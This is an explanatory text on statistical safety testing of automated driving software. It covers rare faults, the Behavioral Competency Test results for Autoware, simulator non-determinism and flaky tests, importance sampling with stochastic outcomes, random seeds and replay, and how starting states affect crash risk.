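At IBM, Adams studied nine large software products and found that many faults hardly ever cause failures. Zhao reports that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use, though Zhao and colleagues had earlier put the share at over 60%. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of faults repaired is therefore a poor measure of how much safer a product has become.

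Car developers cannot ignore 5,000-year faults. Five thousand years is about 44 million hours, so if each failure killed someone, five such faults would together cause about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which is above the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷. Developers should still repair the frequent faults first, but a car can meet the limit only if it has very few deadly faults, even ones this rare.

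### The Behavioral Competency Test

The Michigan group's Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate. Liu and colleagues pair it with the Behavioral Competency Test, a targeted test of basic driving skills such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in or turning left across traffic.

For most skills, the testers grade cases by how hard the car must brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, using recorded human driving to set the boundaries. A cut-in is trivial if braking at 0.27 m/s² or less is enough, high-risk if the car needs more than 4.41 m/s², and infeasible above 7.06 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road. Low- and medium-risk cases fall between trivial and high-risk. The testers leave out trivial and infeasible cases and place the rest more densely where the risk is higher. They run each case three times, and a collision in any run fails the car on that skill.

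Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving software package, on 14 skills using 783 simulated cases. It passed six and failed eight. The six it passed were responding to cut-ins, following another vehicle, responding to a vehicle drifting in from the next lane, yielding to pedestrians at a crosswalk, stopping for a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying traffic lights.

| Failed skill | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
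|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right into its path | 72 | 3% |
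| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

These percentages help developers decide what to fix. For example, Autoware did not steer aside for the oncoming vehicle in any of 153 runs. But the percentages are not crash rates for real driving, because the testers did not weight the cases by how often they occur.

Leaving out trivial cases is also questionable. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and they conclude that testing should cover routine driving. Routine driving makes up most of the miles, so that figure doesn't show that it is riskier per mile. But a fault such as braking for the shadow of a bridge would appear in the easy cases that this test omits.

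### Does passing one case mean passing its neighbours?

A few dozen cases can stand for a whole skill only if the car behaves similarly in similar cases. The Michigan group assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass any other within a certain distance of it, measured in parameters such as gap and relative speed. The radius of this neighbourhood is 1/δ, where δ is the risk assigned to the case, so a pass in an easy case counts for a wider area. After n passed cases, their confidence that the car has the skill is

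Conf(n) = 1 − ∫ p(A | c, c₁, …, cₙ) q(c) dc

Here c is a possible case, c₁ to cₙ are the passed cases, and p(A | c, c₁, …, cₙ) is the probability of a crash in c given those passes. The integral covers all the neighbourhoods together, and q(c) gives more weight to easier cases. The testers need the smallest n for which Conf(n) exceeds their target of 95%.

The result depends on the crash probability near a passed case, which the group did not measure. They set the probability of no hidden failure there to 1. Taken literally, this makes the integral zero and the confidence 100% after one passed case, however the car drives. The 95% therefore probably describes how much of the range of cases the neighbourhoods cover. It isn't the chance that the car is safe in them, and it couldn't be converted into a failure rate because q(c) does not reflect real traffic.

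Without the assumption, the evidence is weak. If the 36 cut-in cases had been a random sample of natural cut-ins, passing all of them would show only that, with 95% confidence, Autoware crashes in fewer than about 8% of cut-ins.

Some of the results support the assumption. In the cut-in runs, Autoware's average braking was always between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², whatever the situation required, so it will probably behave much the same in neighbouring cases. But the same consistency could be dangerous where a cut-in requires harder braking, and the test included few such cases. The testers had classed at least 43 of the 108 runs as high-risk, yet by their later calculation only two required more than 2 m/s². The two calculations evidently use different assumptions, and the size of each neighbourhood depends on the first calculation, the one used to class runs by risk.

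Other results count against it. The fault that left Autoware stuck in a roundabout appeared only when the merging vehicle was in one particular position relative to the car. A neighbourhood wide enough to save many tests could easily contain such a position. Autoware also passed about 97% of the runs in which it turned left across traffic and crashed in the rest, so passing most tests of a skill does not rule out failing others. But the failed runs may all have been harder than the passed ones. If so, the smaller neighbourhoods around hard cases would partly allow for them.

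Scenarios with similar starting values can also differ in their surrounding traffic. The cut-in test involves one other vehicle and ends once a collision with it is no longer possible. Autoware passed, mostly by braking more cautiously than necessary. In the crash that Sun and colleagues describe, Autoware also avoided the vehicle that cut in, but the vehicle behind Autoware then hit it. A test without a following vehicle could not have revealed this problem, however many times Autoware passed.

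The group could check the assumption by running new cases midway between neighbouring cases that passed. If 300 randomly chosen midpoints produced no crash, the group could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such midpoints would produce one. A crash at any of them would show that the neighbourhoods were too large.

### When to stop testing

Zhao and colleagues argue that the stopping rule should depend on how much remaining risk the assessor will accept. For acceptance testing, the 3/θ rule then gives the number of operational scenarios the system must complete without a failure, which is 300,000 for a limit θ of 10⁻⁵.

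The tester must decide in advance how many scenarios to run and how many failures to allow. A plan that allows one failure needs about 474,000 scenarios. If the tester stops at 300,000 when there are no failures, but continues to 474,000 after one, a car exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Debug testing supports a more practical rule, which is to keep searching only while it is worth the effort. If a fault is still present, one more targeted test reduces the expected risk by about q_f × d. Testers can reasonably stop when they have covered the catalogue and the faults they are still finding would rarely cause harm in operation. Judging this requires a rough estimate of q_f for each fault found, which a coverage percentage doesn't provide. If testers stop finding faults, the tests may also be badly matched to the faults that remain.

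Operational tests of a very safe car almost never produce a failure, so Frankl and colleagues see targeted testing as the only realistic way to make such a system safer still. But targeted testing cannot show that the system has become safer.

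## What if the same scenario ends differently each time?

Most of the examples so far treat a crash as a fixed property of the concrete scenario: the car crashes whenever the gap is under two metres and never otherwise. In practice, a tester who runs the same scenario twice with the same software sometimes sees a crash only once. This is *non-determinism*, and the formula for average hazard needs one change to allow for it. The score h(x) is no longer 0 or 1 but the probability of a crash in scenario x:

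h(x) = Σ I(s) P(s | x)

Here s is a state sequence that the scenario can produce, P(s | x) is the probability of that sequence, and I(s) is 1 if it contains a crash and 0 if not. The average hazard becomes

θ = ∫ [Σ I(s) P(s | x)] p(x) dx

The average now runs over scenarios and over the state sequences that each one can produce. Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 leaves less than two metres, and the car crashes in only half of these. Suppose also that one cut-in in 1,000 leaves between two and five metres, and the car crashes in one in 1,000 of these. The average hazard of a cut-in is then 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ = 6 × 10⁻⁶.

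Statisticians call such a simulator *stochastic*. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) defines the term to mean that the input determines only the distribution of the outcome. How much randomness remains depends on what the tester includes in x. If x listed every driver's choices, every sensor error and the arrival time of every message inside the car's computer, each scenario would have exactly one ending and h(x) would be 0 or 1 again, though θ would be the same. Testers can't set most of these things, so they have to average over them.

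### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Example | Also present on the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users' choices | A simulated driver brakes in some runs and not in others | Yes |
| Sensor noise | A simulated laser sensor loses faint reflections at random | Yes |
| Message timing | The car's planner receives a position later than in the previous run | Yes, but perhaps with different delays |
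| Order of calculations in the simulator | Parallel tasks finish in a different sequence | No |
| Randomness in the driving program | The program picks at random among several possible paths | Yes |

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin distinguish randomness that developers add on purpose from unintended randomness. Developers can add randomness by sampling simulated drivers' actions from a probability distribution, or by making a sensor occasionally lose data. Unintended randomness comes from bugs and from the software underneath the simulator. It is harder to control, and nobody has chosen its probabilities to match real traffic.

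Some of the variation between runs begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so in standard computer arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, argue that rounding alone doesn't prevent a simulation from being repeatable, because the same processor makes the same error if it does the same sums in the same order. The results change when the order changes, for example because a background process interrupts the simulator. This is a particular risk with simulators built on game engines, because their developers prioritize fast graphics over repeatable results.

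Message timing affects the driving program itself. Such a program consists of modules that find the car's position, detect obstacles, predict their movements and plan a path. Each module runs at its own pace, and the planner uses the latest message it has received from each of the others. If a message arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses an older one. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. Its planner always returns the same path for the same messages, but it seldom receives exactly the same messages twice. When they reran their scenarios, on average only 0.5% of the planned paths exactly matched those from the first run.

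Liu and colleagues attribute the non-determinism of modern autonomous vehicles to deep learning. That explanation looks incomplete for Autoware, the program they tested. Autoware's developers confirmed to Huai and colleagues that its planner is deterministic, yet its planned paths varied when the researchers repeated whole scenarios. Message timing could explain the variation without randomness in a neural network.

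### What happens when testers repeat a scenario

Chance and colleagues measured how much variation a simulator produces without any driving program. In CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, they sent vehicles and pedestrians along fixed routes through a T-junction 1,000 times. They considered a standard deviation of up to 1 cm in position acceptable. In the worst case, the standard deviation reached 59 cm. It stayed within 1 cm when they kept the load on the computer at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision. Running many simulations at once on one machine to save time could therefore change the results.

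Rare differences between runs are easy to miss. In an early experiment, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no such difference and might have concluded that the simulator was deterministic.

Osikowicz and colleagues tested complete driving programs. In the CARLA simulator, they tested a neural network that drives using camera and laser data on 220 ready-made scenarios, each a route of about 150 metres with one dangerous event. They ran each scenario ten times, and the outcome changed in 96 (44%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they used the small neural network that comes with it, and the outcome changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. They warn against comparing the two simulators directly, because both the driving programs and the scenarios differed.

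The 44% is the share of scenarios in which the number of violations of any kind differed between runs. Violations include driving too slowly, so a changed outcome does not necessarily mean that a crash appeared or disappeared. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most, but this version of CARLA has a known fault in detecting collisions, which may account for some of the variation.

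To find the cause, they compared the recorded observations and actions from repeated runs and looked for the first difference. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations, which suggests the cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, 58 of them at the first or second observation. In nine, the first difference came from the driving program. This method finds only the earliest difference, so other sources of variation might appear later in the CARLA runs if its developers fixed the set-up.

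A concrete scenario includes its starting state, so strictly speaking, many of these runs tested several almost identical scenarios rather than one. In one scenario file, a vehicle was supposed to cut in on a motorway. In one run, it pulled ahead of the car before changing lanes, and the collision was severe enough to stop the car. In another, it changed lanes while still behind the car, and the car recovered from a milder collision. A tester who looked only at the file would have thought the two runs were the same test.

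Huai and colleagues used eight programs that search for dangerous scenarios to generate 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, and ran each one ten times. They report that 187 had unstable collision outcomes. That is 3% of the total, but most of the scenarios may never have come close to a crash. Of the 658 that crashed on the first run, 471 crashed in every rerun and the other 187, or 28%, did not. Because this matches the reported count, the count appears to leave out scenarios that avoided a crash on the first run and crashed later. There could be many of these, since a scenario with a crash probability of 0.2 has an 80% chance of avoiding a crash on its first run.

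Each round of reruns reproduced between 86% and 91% of the 658 crashes. Some decline is expected whenever testers select scenarios because they crashed once, since the selection favours runs with bad luck. A list of crashes from a search therefore overstates how many would happen again.

In one scenario, Apollo had to drive round a stationary vehicle near a traffic light. It usually stopped well behind another vehicle waiting at the light, but in 4 of 20 runs it drew up alongside that vehicle, then turned left from a straight-only lane and hit it. The estimated crash probability is therefore 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.44. Elsewhere in the paper, the same crash recurs only once after 18 reruns.

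How often a repeated test changes its result varies widely between simulators and driving programs. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random tests ten times each with five combinations of simulator and driving program. Depending on the combination, the pass/fail result changed in 0% to 74% of tests. With CARLA and one driving program, results on lane-keeping changed in 40% of tests and results on distance from other vehicles in 4%. A single figure for CARLA therefore means little without the driving program and the requirement tested.

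They also watched recordings of 40 unstable tests to see whether the simulator had simply broken down. Only one was physically impossible, because the street disappeared from under the car. They conclude that testers should not discard unstable results. They kept eight tests in which the car suddenly began to spin, reasoning that a faulty controller could cause this. But a physically possible event may be far more common in the simulator than on the road.

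### When nobody knows the probabilities

The formula for h(x) requires a probability for every state sequence, and sometimes we have no basis for assigning one. Suppose a van cuts in and its driver may then brake. The car crashes with probability 0.2 if the driver brakes and 0.01 if not. If one driver in ten brakes, h(x) is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.029. If nobody knows how many brake, an analyst can say only that h(x) lies between 0.01 and 0.2. A simulator that tosses a coin to decide whether the driver brakes would give 0.105, but that figure is correct only if half of drivers brake.

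Probabilistic model checking keeps known probabilities separate from open choices. An analyst models the system as a *Markov decision process*, in which some steps happen with stated probabilities and others are choices with no probabilities attached. A program then calculates the lowest and highest probability of an event over every possible way of making the choices. In this field, "non-determinism" means only the open choices.

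*Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (Päßler, ter Beek and colleagues, 2023) models an underwater robot that searches for a pipeline and then inspects it. The model assigns probabilities to random events. For example, in each step of a search at high altitude, the robot finds the pipeline with probability 0.59, keeps searching with probability 0.4 and has a thruster failure with probability 0.01. The robot's controller can choose among up to three altitudes, depending on how clear the water is, but the model assigns no probabilities to these choices.

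| | Short inspection, murky water | Long inspection, clear water |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected energy use | 24.78 | 59.08 |
| Highest expected energy use | 44.39 | 4,723.29 |
| Lowest probability of avoiding all unsafe states | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The last row is a guarantee within the model that the robot has at least a 65% chance of avoiding every unsafe state on the short inspection, whatever altitudes the controller chooses. The highest energy figure shows the drawback of allowing every possible choice, including controllers no engineer would build. It comes with an expected mission time of about 1,316 steps, which works out to roughly 3.6 units of energy per step. An ordinary step uses 1 unit and switching between low and high altitude uses 4, so the worst controller probably spends most of the mission changing altitude.

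For average hazard, the same method would give a lowest and a highest θ. If the highest θ is below the safety threshold, the assessor doesn't need the missing probabilities. If the threshold falls between the two, the assessor has to find data on the choices or rule some of them out. The proposal by He and colleagues to assume the worst behaviour that is reasonable to expect from other road users amounts to reporting the highest θ after excluding absurd choices.

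### What three runs can show

In the Michigan group's Behavioral Competency Test, a case fails if any of its three runs ends in a collision. If each run independently has probability h of a collision, the chance that all three pass is (1 − h)³.

| Crash probability per run | Chance that three runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 51% | 14 |
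| 0.05 | 86% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 299 |

A car that crashes one time in five in a given case is therefore slightly more likely to pass that case than to fail it. At 95% confidence, three clean runs rule out only crash probabilities above 0.63. The variation between runs also weakens the group's assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, since it might not pass even the same case again.

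In the published results, some cases ended differently from run to run. The collision percentages from Liu and colleagues correspond to 109 of 153 runs for a vehicle drifting into the lane from the opposite direction, 7 of 273 for left turns across traffic, and 8 of 120 for merging into a roundabout. If all three runs of every case had ended the same way, these counts would be multiples of three, but none of them are.

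The rule is more likely to detect a small weakness across a whole skill than a large one confined to a single case. A car with a crash probability of 0.01 in every cut-in case would pass all 108 runs only 34% of the time. A car with a crash probability of 0.2 in one case and zero in the others would pass 51% of the time.

The car fails the full test if it fails any case, so the result also depends on how many cases there are. A car with a crash probability of 0.001 in each run would have about a 10% chance of passing all 783 cases. Adding cases would lower that chance, even though the car would be no worse.

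### Repeat old scenarios or try new ones?

A tester with a fixed number of runs can spend them on many scenarios or on repeats of a few. Suppose the tester draws scenarios from the operational distribution, runs each one r times, and makes N runs in total. The variance of the estimate of θ is

(r × between + within) / N

*Between* is the variance of the crash probability h(x) from one scenario to another. *Within* is the average of h(x)(1 − h(x)), the variance due to luck when the tester runs the same scenario again. Repeats average out the luck within each scenario but leave fewer scenarios to represent the domain. Since r multiplies only *Between*, the estimate's variance is lowest when r is 1.

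Suppose the car has a crash probability of 0.2 in one scenario in 100 and zero in all others, so θ is 0.002. Then *between* is 0.000396 and *within* is 0.0016. The table shows what 100,000 runs would achieve.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Standard error as a share of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 7% |
| 3 | about 33,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 12% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 32% |

With one run per scenario, the two terms add up to θ(1 − θ), which gives the same standard error as for deterministic scenarios. Non-determinism therefore doesn't increase the number of runs needed to estimate the average, and the tester doesn't need to know which scenarios are unstable. If the scenarios were completely deterministic, repeating them would give no new information.

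Ko and Byon (2022), in *Optimal budget allocation for stochastic simulation with importance sampling*, prove that one run per scenario is best when testers draw scenarios from their natural distribution. They assume that drawing a new scenario takes almost no time. This is reasonable in a simulator but not on a test track, where a team may need an hour to arrange vehicles and dummies. If setting up a scenario takes k times as long as a run, the best number of runs per scenario is about √(k × within/between). In the example, this gives six runs when k is 9.

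Judging a single scenario, however, requires repeated runs. Measuring a crash probability of 0.2 to within a standard error of 0.02 takes 400 runs. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a preliminary check with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. This check can reveal that a simulator is unstable, but consistent results don't establish that it is stable, because ten runs can easily miss a rare crash. They have an 89% chance of producing at least one crash if the crash probability is 0.2, but only a 10% chance if it is 0.01.

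Repeating tests also helps find faults. Amini and colleagues compared running each random test once with running it ten times and keeping the worst result. In CARLA, running each test ten times revealed 66 tests in which a driving program called Pylot failed to keep a safe distance from other vehicles, compared with 19 when each test was run once. But the worst of ten runs overstates the average hazard. A scenario with a crash probability of 0.2 would count as a crash 89% of the time.

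### Importance sampling when the outcome is uncertain

The ideal test distribution for importance sampling, proportional to p(x)h(x), assumes deterministic scenarios. With a stochastic simulator and one run per scenario, the ideal becomes

q(x) ∝ p(x)√h(x)

The square root comes from minimising the variance. A crash in scenario x has a weight of p(x)/q(x) and happens with probability h(x), so the part of the variance that depends on q is ∫ h(x)p(x)²/q(x) dx. This is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√h(x). If h(x) is always 0 or 1, then √h(x) = h(x) and the formula gives the old ideal.

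Because of the square root, the new formula gives more tests than the old one to scenarios that are common but only occasionally end in a crash. Suppose 1 in 100,000 cut-ins is of a kind that always ends in a crash, and 1 in 1,000 is of a kind that has a 1% chance of ending in one. Each group contributes 10⁻⁵ to θ. The old formula would split the tests equally between them, while the new formula gives the second group about 91%. This reduces the number of tests needed for a relative error of 10% from 4,950 to about 2,930. Plain random sampling would need five million. Some random error remains under the new formula because the same scenario can end differently from run to run, and no choice of scenarios can remove it.

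Choe, Byon and Chen worked out in 2015 how to combine this with repeats. They were studying wind turbines, where x is the wind condition and the turbulence varies from run to run. As Ko and Byon restate their result, a tester who makes N runs in total should draw scenarios from

q(x) ∝ p(x)√(h(x)(1 − h(x))/N + h(x)²)

and give each scenario a number of runs proportional to √(h(x)(1 − h(x))) × p(x)/q(x). A scenario that always ends in a crash has no luck to average out, so it needs no repeats beyond the first run.

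Ko and Byon then asked how many different inputs to draw. In theory, it is usually best to draw as many inputs as there are runs, but the formula then assigns fractions of a run to some inputs. Rounding every fraction to one run loses some of the benefit. They recommend the square-root formula instead, which assumes one run per input from the start.

Both formulas again depend on a surrogate model for the crash probabilities, and its accuracy affects whether repeats help. Ko and Byon tested surrogates of different accuracy in an experiment with 1,000 runs and a true probability of 0.05. With an exact surrogate, the version with repeats worked best with about 50 inputs. With a less accurate surrogate, it needed 300 to 500 inputs, and its standard error was 0.0041, compared with 0.0042 for one run per input. With the least accurate surrogate, one run per input gave the smallest error. Repeats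 waste runs if a poor surrogate leads to the wrong scenarios being repeated.

Testers can also improve the test distribution in stages. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) takes a common method for approximating the ideal distribution and adapts it to simulators whose outcomes vary even when the scenario is the same.

### Fixed seeds, discarded tests and replay

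A simulator's intended randomness comes from a formula that produces a long series of numbers from a starting value, called the *seed*. With the same seed, the simulated drivers make the same choices and the sensors lose the same data, if nothing else differs. This makes a failure easier to investigate and lets a developer compare two versions of the software under the same conditions.

A fixed seed shows only one of a scenario's outcomes. If a scenario has a crash probability of 0.2 and all the randomness is intended, the chosen seed has an 80% chance of producing no crash. The car then passes however often the tester repeats the run, and h(x) appears to be zero. Using one seed for every scenario can also distort the average. If that seed makes a sensor fail three seconds into each run, the tests never show what happens when it fails at four seconds, however many scenarios the tester draws.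 The tester can avoid both problems by using a new random seed for each run and recording it. The runs then sample from the full range of outcomes, and the tester can still reproduce any crash that the seed controls.

Seeds do not control message timing or the order in which parallel tasks finish. Chance and colleagues tried several settings meant to make CARLA's underlying game engine more deterministic, but none made a significant difference. Limiting the load on the computer helped more. They also advise testers to end each run at the first collision, because positions vary too much afterwards. That works for a crash/no-crash score, but expected severity may depend on what happens after the first impact, such as whether the car slides into oncoming traffic.

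Some researchers discard unstable tests, which can remove most of the hazard from the average. In the example where one scenario in 100 has a crash probability of 0.2, all the hazard comes from unstable scenarios. A tester who ran every scenario ten times and dropped those with mixed results would be left with almost no crashes and an estimate close to zero, when the true value is 0.002.

Huai and colleagues take another approach to unstable tests. Their method records the messages between Apollo's modules during a run, works out afterwards which ones the planner used for each decision, and then gives the planner the same messages again. It reproduced the faulty path in all 658 scenarios that had ended in a crash, and 97% of all planned paths exactly. It also cut the average time to reproduce a failure by between 44% and 78%, depending on which program had generated the scenarios. The method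 works out the planner's inputs after the run because recording them directly slowed the planner by about 23%, which could itself change the outcome.

Replay shows a developer which decision led to a crash, but not how often the crash would happen. It also tests a repaired planner only on messages that the old one received. In a complete run, the repaired planner might drive differently from the first second and avoid the situation that led to the crash, or get into a different dangerous one. Huai and colleagues accept that their method does not remove non-determinism from the complete system. The developer still needs 299 complete runs without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a repair has reduced a scenario's crash probability from 0.2 to below 0.01.

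## How much depends on the starting state, and on how the system got there?

Over a few seconds, whether a system fails can depend almost entirely on its starting state. Over a long run, the starting state usually matters little because the system passes through many other states. Scenarios are short, so testers have to choose their starting states carefully. In real use, the system partly determines that state by how it drove beforehand.

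### Survival as a function of the start

Let Z(t, s) be the probability that a system gets through t time steps without a failure if it starts in state s. The hazard score of a scenario that starts in s and lasts t steps is then 1 − Z(t, s). An analyst can calculate Z by working backwards from the end. With no steps left, Z is 1 in every safe state. For each additional step,

Z(t + 1, s) = Σ P(s′ | s) Z(t, s′)

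where P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and the sum runs over the safe states.

For example, a car might have two safe states, *calm* and *tense*. From calm, it stays calm with probability 0.99 and turns tense with probability 0.01, perhaps because another vehicle has pulled in close ahead. From tense, it returns to calm with probability 0.5, stays tense with probability 0.49 and crashes with probability 0.01. Over one step, Z is 1 from calm and 0.99 from tense. Over two steps, it is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 from calm and 0.5 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.9851 from tense. Repeating the calculation gives the following crash probabilities.

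| Steps | Calm start | Tense start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 19.1% |
| 10,000 | 85.4% | 85.7% |

Only a tense car can crash, so the crash risk over one step depends entirely on the starting state. After about ten steps, the cars still running crash at about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per step from either start, because by then they spend about 1.9% of their steps in the tense state and crash in one in 100 of those steps.

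A tense start still has a small lasting effect. The car has a 1 in 51 chance of crashing before it first becomes calm (0.01 out of 0.51), and after that it faces the same risk as a car that started calm. Its chance of surviving a long run is therefore about 2% lower. Over 10,000 steps, it is 14.3% rather than 14.6%.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, show that many systems behave in this way. For large t,

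Z(t, s) ≈ c φ(s) γᵗ

Here γ is the long-run probability of surviving one more step, which is the same for every start. The function φ(s) is the relative safety of starting in s, and c is a constant. Formally, γ is the dominant eigenvalue of the backward calculation and φ is its eigenfunction. In the example, γ is about 0.99981, and φ is 2% lower for tense than for calm. Separating γ from φ lets us compare the safety of different starts even though almost any system fails eventually, which makes the probability of surviving forever zero from every start.

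Jang and his colleagues also estimate these quantities from recorded runs, without a model of the system. They trained a robot arm to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan, using 150 successful attempts and 203 failed ones. In one run, the estimated safety score dropped when the gripper had a poor hold on the bowl, before any almonds spilled. The robot did best when it scored 50 possible movements and made the one ranked tenth. Choosing the highest-scoring movement worked less well, which the researchers attribute to movements unlike those in the data. The method is hard to apply to a very safe car because it needs many recorded failures, and the car's developers have few.

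The starting states also affect the average hazard. If a tester ran one-step scenarios with the example car and started half of them in the tense state, the crash rate would be 0.005, about 26 times the long-run rate. To reproduce the long-run rate, the tester would have to start only 1.9% of the scenarios in the tense state, or weight the results to reflect that share.

### When the start is not forgotten

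The approximation requires that the system can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. A permanent fault breaks this condition. Suppose one car in 100 leaves the workshop with a misaligned camera, and driving never corrects it. These cars crash on one trip in 1,000 and the others on one trip in 100,000, so the faulty 1% cause about half of the fleet's crashes. As the faulty cars crash and drop out, the fleet's crash rate falls towards that of the sound cars. The long-run rate therefore describes only the sound cars and understates the risk to a passenger in a faulty one.

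Even when the condition holds, the starting state can matter a lot if the system recovers slowly. If the example car had only a 0.005 probability per step of returning from tense to calm, a car that started tense would crash before becoming calm two times out of three.

Driving programs can be sensitive to where they start. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, rebuilt recorded drives as simulated scenes and tested UniAD, a program that drives from camera images. Its driving score was 0.52 when it started on the recorded path and 0.25 when it started three metres to one side. UniAD detected objects almost as well from the shifted position, so missed objects do not explain the drop, though other parts of its perception may have been worse.

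### What the starting state leaves out

Testers usually describe the start of a scenario by physical quantities. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a research review, gives the vehicles' initial position, speed and heading as examples. But driving software also has memory, so two identical cars at the same place and speed may act differently if one has been tracking a cyclist for three seconds and the other has just started up.

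*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) distinguishes a Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone, from a history-dependent policy, which can also use earlier states and actions. The backward calculation works only if the state s includes everything that affects what happens next. If a car has a memory, s must include it, but a tester who treats the car as a black box cannot set that memory directly.

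A test that begins too abruptly can produce a crash that would not happen on the road. Suppose a car is going 15 metres per second when a pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after about 24 metres. If the software has only just started and its tracker needs another second to confirm the pedestrian, the car needs about 39 metres to stop, so it hits them. An abrupt start can also hide faults, because restarting the software clears errors that build up during a drive, such as a slowly drifting estimate of the car's position.

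The usual remedy is a warm-up period, in which the car drives normally before the scenario begins. But this gives the tester less control over the starting state, because the car may slow down or change lanes. Simulated drivers need some history too. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a test of simulated traffic, provides one second of recorded movement before each eight-second run. This shows how fast everyone is moving, but it would leave out a motorcycle that disappeared behind a lorry three seconds earlier.

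### Starts from which no driver could avoid a crash

Some starting states make a crash certain. Suppose a vehicle cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower than the car behind it. If that car needs half a second to react and can brake at 7 m/s², it closes the gap by 5 metres before braking and by another 7.1 metres while braking. Braking alone cannot prevent a collision if the gap starts at less than about 12 metres.

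It makes sense for a pass/fail test to exclude such starts, as Liu and colleagues do in the Behavioral Competency Test, because every car would fail them. UN Regulation 157, in the text that Lexploria publishes, requires a system to avoid a vehicle that cuts in only if certain conditions are met. One is that the vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In situations the regulation does not specify, the system must minimise the risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The UN adopted a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026, and UN News (2026) reports that it also uses a competent human driver as its standard.

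The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes depends on the assumed driver. If the driver takes a full second to react instead of half a second, the necessary gap grows from 12 to 17 metres. A crash after a 15-metre cut-in would count as unavoidable if the assumed driver is the slower one, but as the car's failure if it is the faster one.

An average that leaves out unavoidable crashes is not a crash rate, because those crashes still happen on the road. Leaving them out can also hide the car's part in creating the dangerous starting state. If the car had been passing the slower traffic at only 5 metres per second, a gap of about 4.3 metres would have been enough. The crash was unavoidable once the other vehicle moved over, but the car could have prevented it by slowing down earlier. Liu and colleagues therefore count the ability to stay out of dangerous situations as part of safe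 driving, for example by not lingering in the blind spot of another driver, who might change lanes without seeing the car.

The example with calm and tense states shows how much this ability can matter. If the car entered the tense state half as often, its long-run crash rate would fall from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ per step. Halving the chance of a crash at each tense step, and adding the difference to the chance of staying in the tense state, would lower the rate by exactly the same amount. A tester who starts every run in the tense state could detect the second improvement but would largely miss the first.

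### When one scenario leads into the next

One way to take account of how a system reached its starting state is to use the end states of one scenario as the starting states of the next. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, summarise each scenario in two parts. The list b gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and the table A gives the probability of ending in each safe state. For two scenarios in a row, the probability of failure is

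b₁ + A₁b₂

The system either fails in the first scenario, or survives it and fails in the second, which starts in the state where the first ended. For a single step of the calm/tense example, b is 0 from calm and 0.01 from tense. For two steps, the formula gives 0.0001 from calm and 0.0149 from tense, as before.

Watson and colleagues applied this method to a model of an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft fails if it strays too far from the line or points too far away from it. The aircraft's neural network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The table gives the highest possible failure probability over two scenarios of 20 steps each, when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the stated position.

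| Lighting | On the line and pointing along it | Near the line, any heading | Far to the right, any heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
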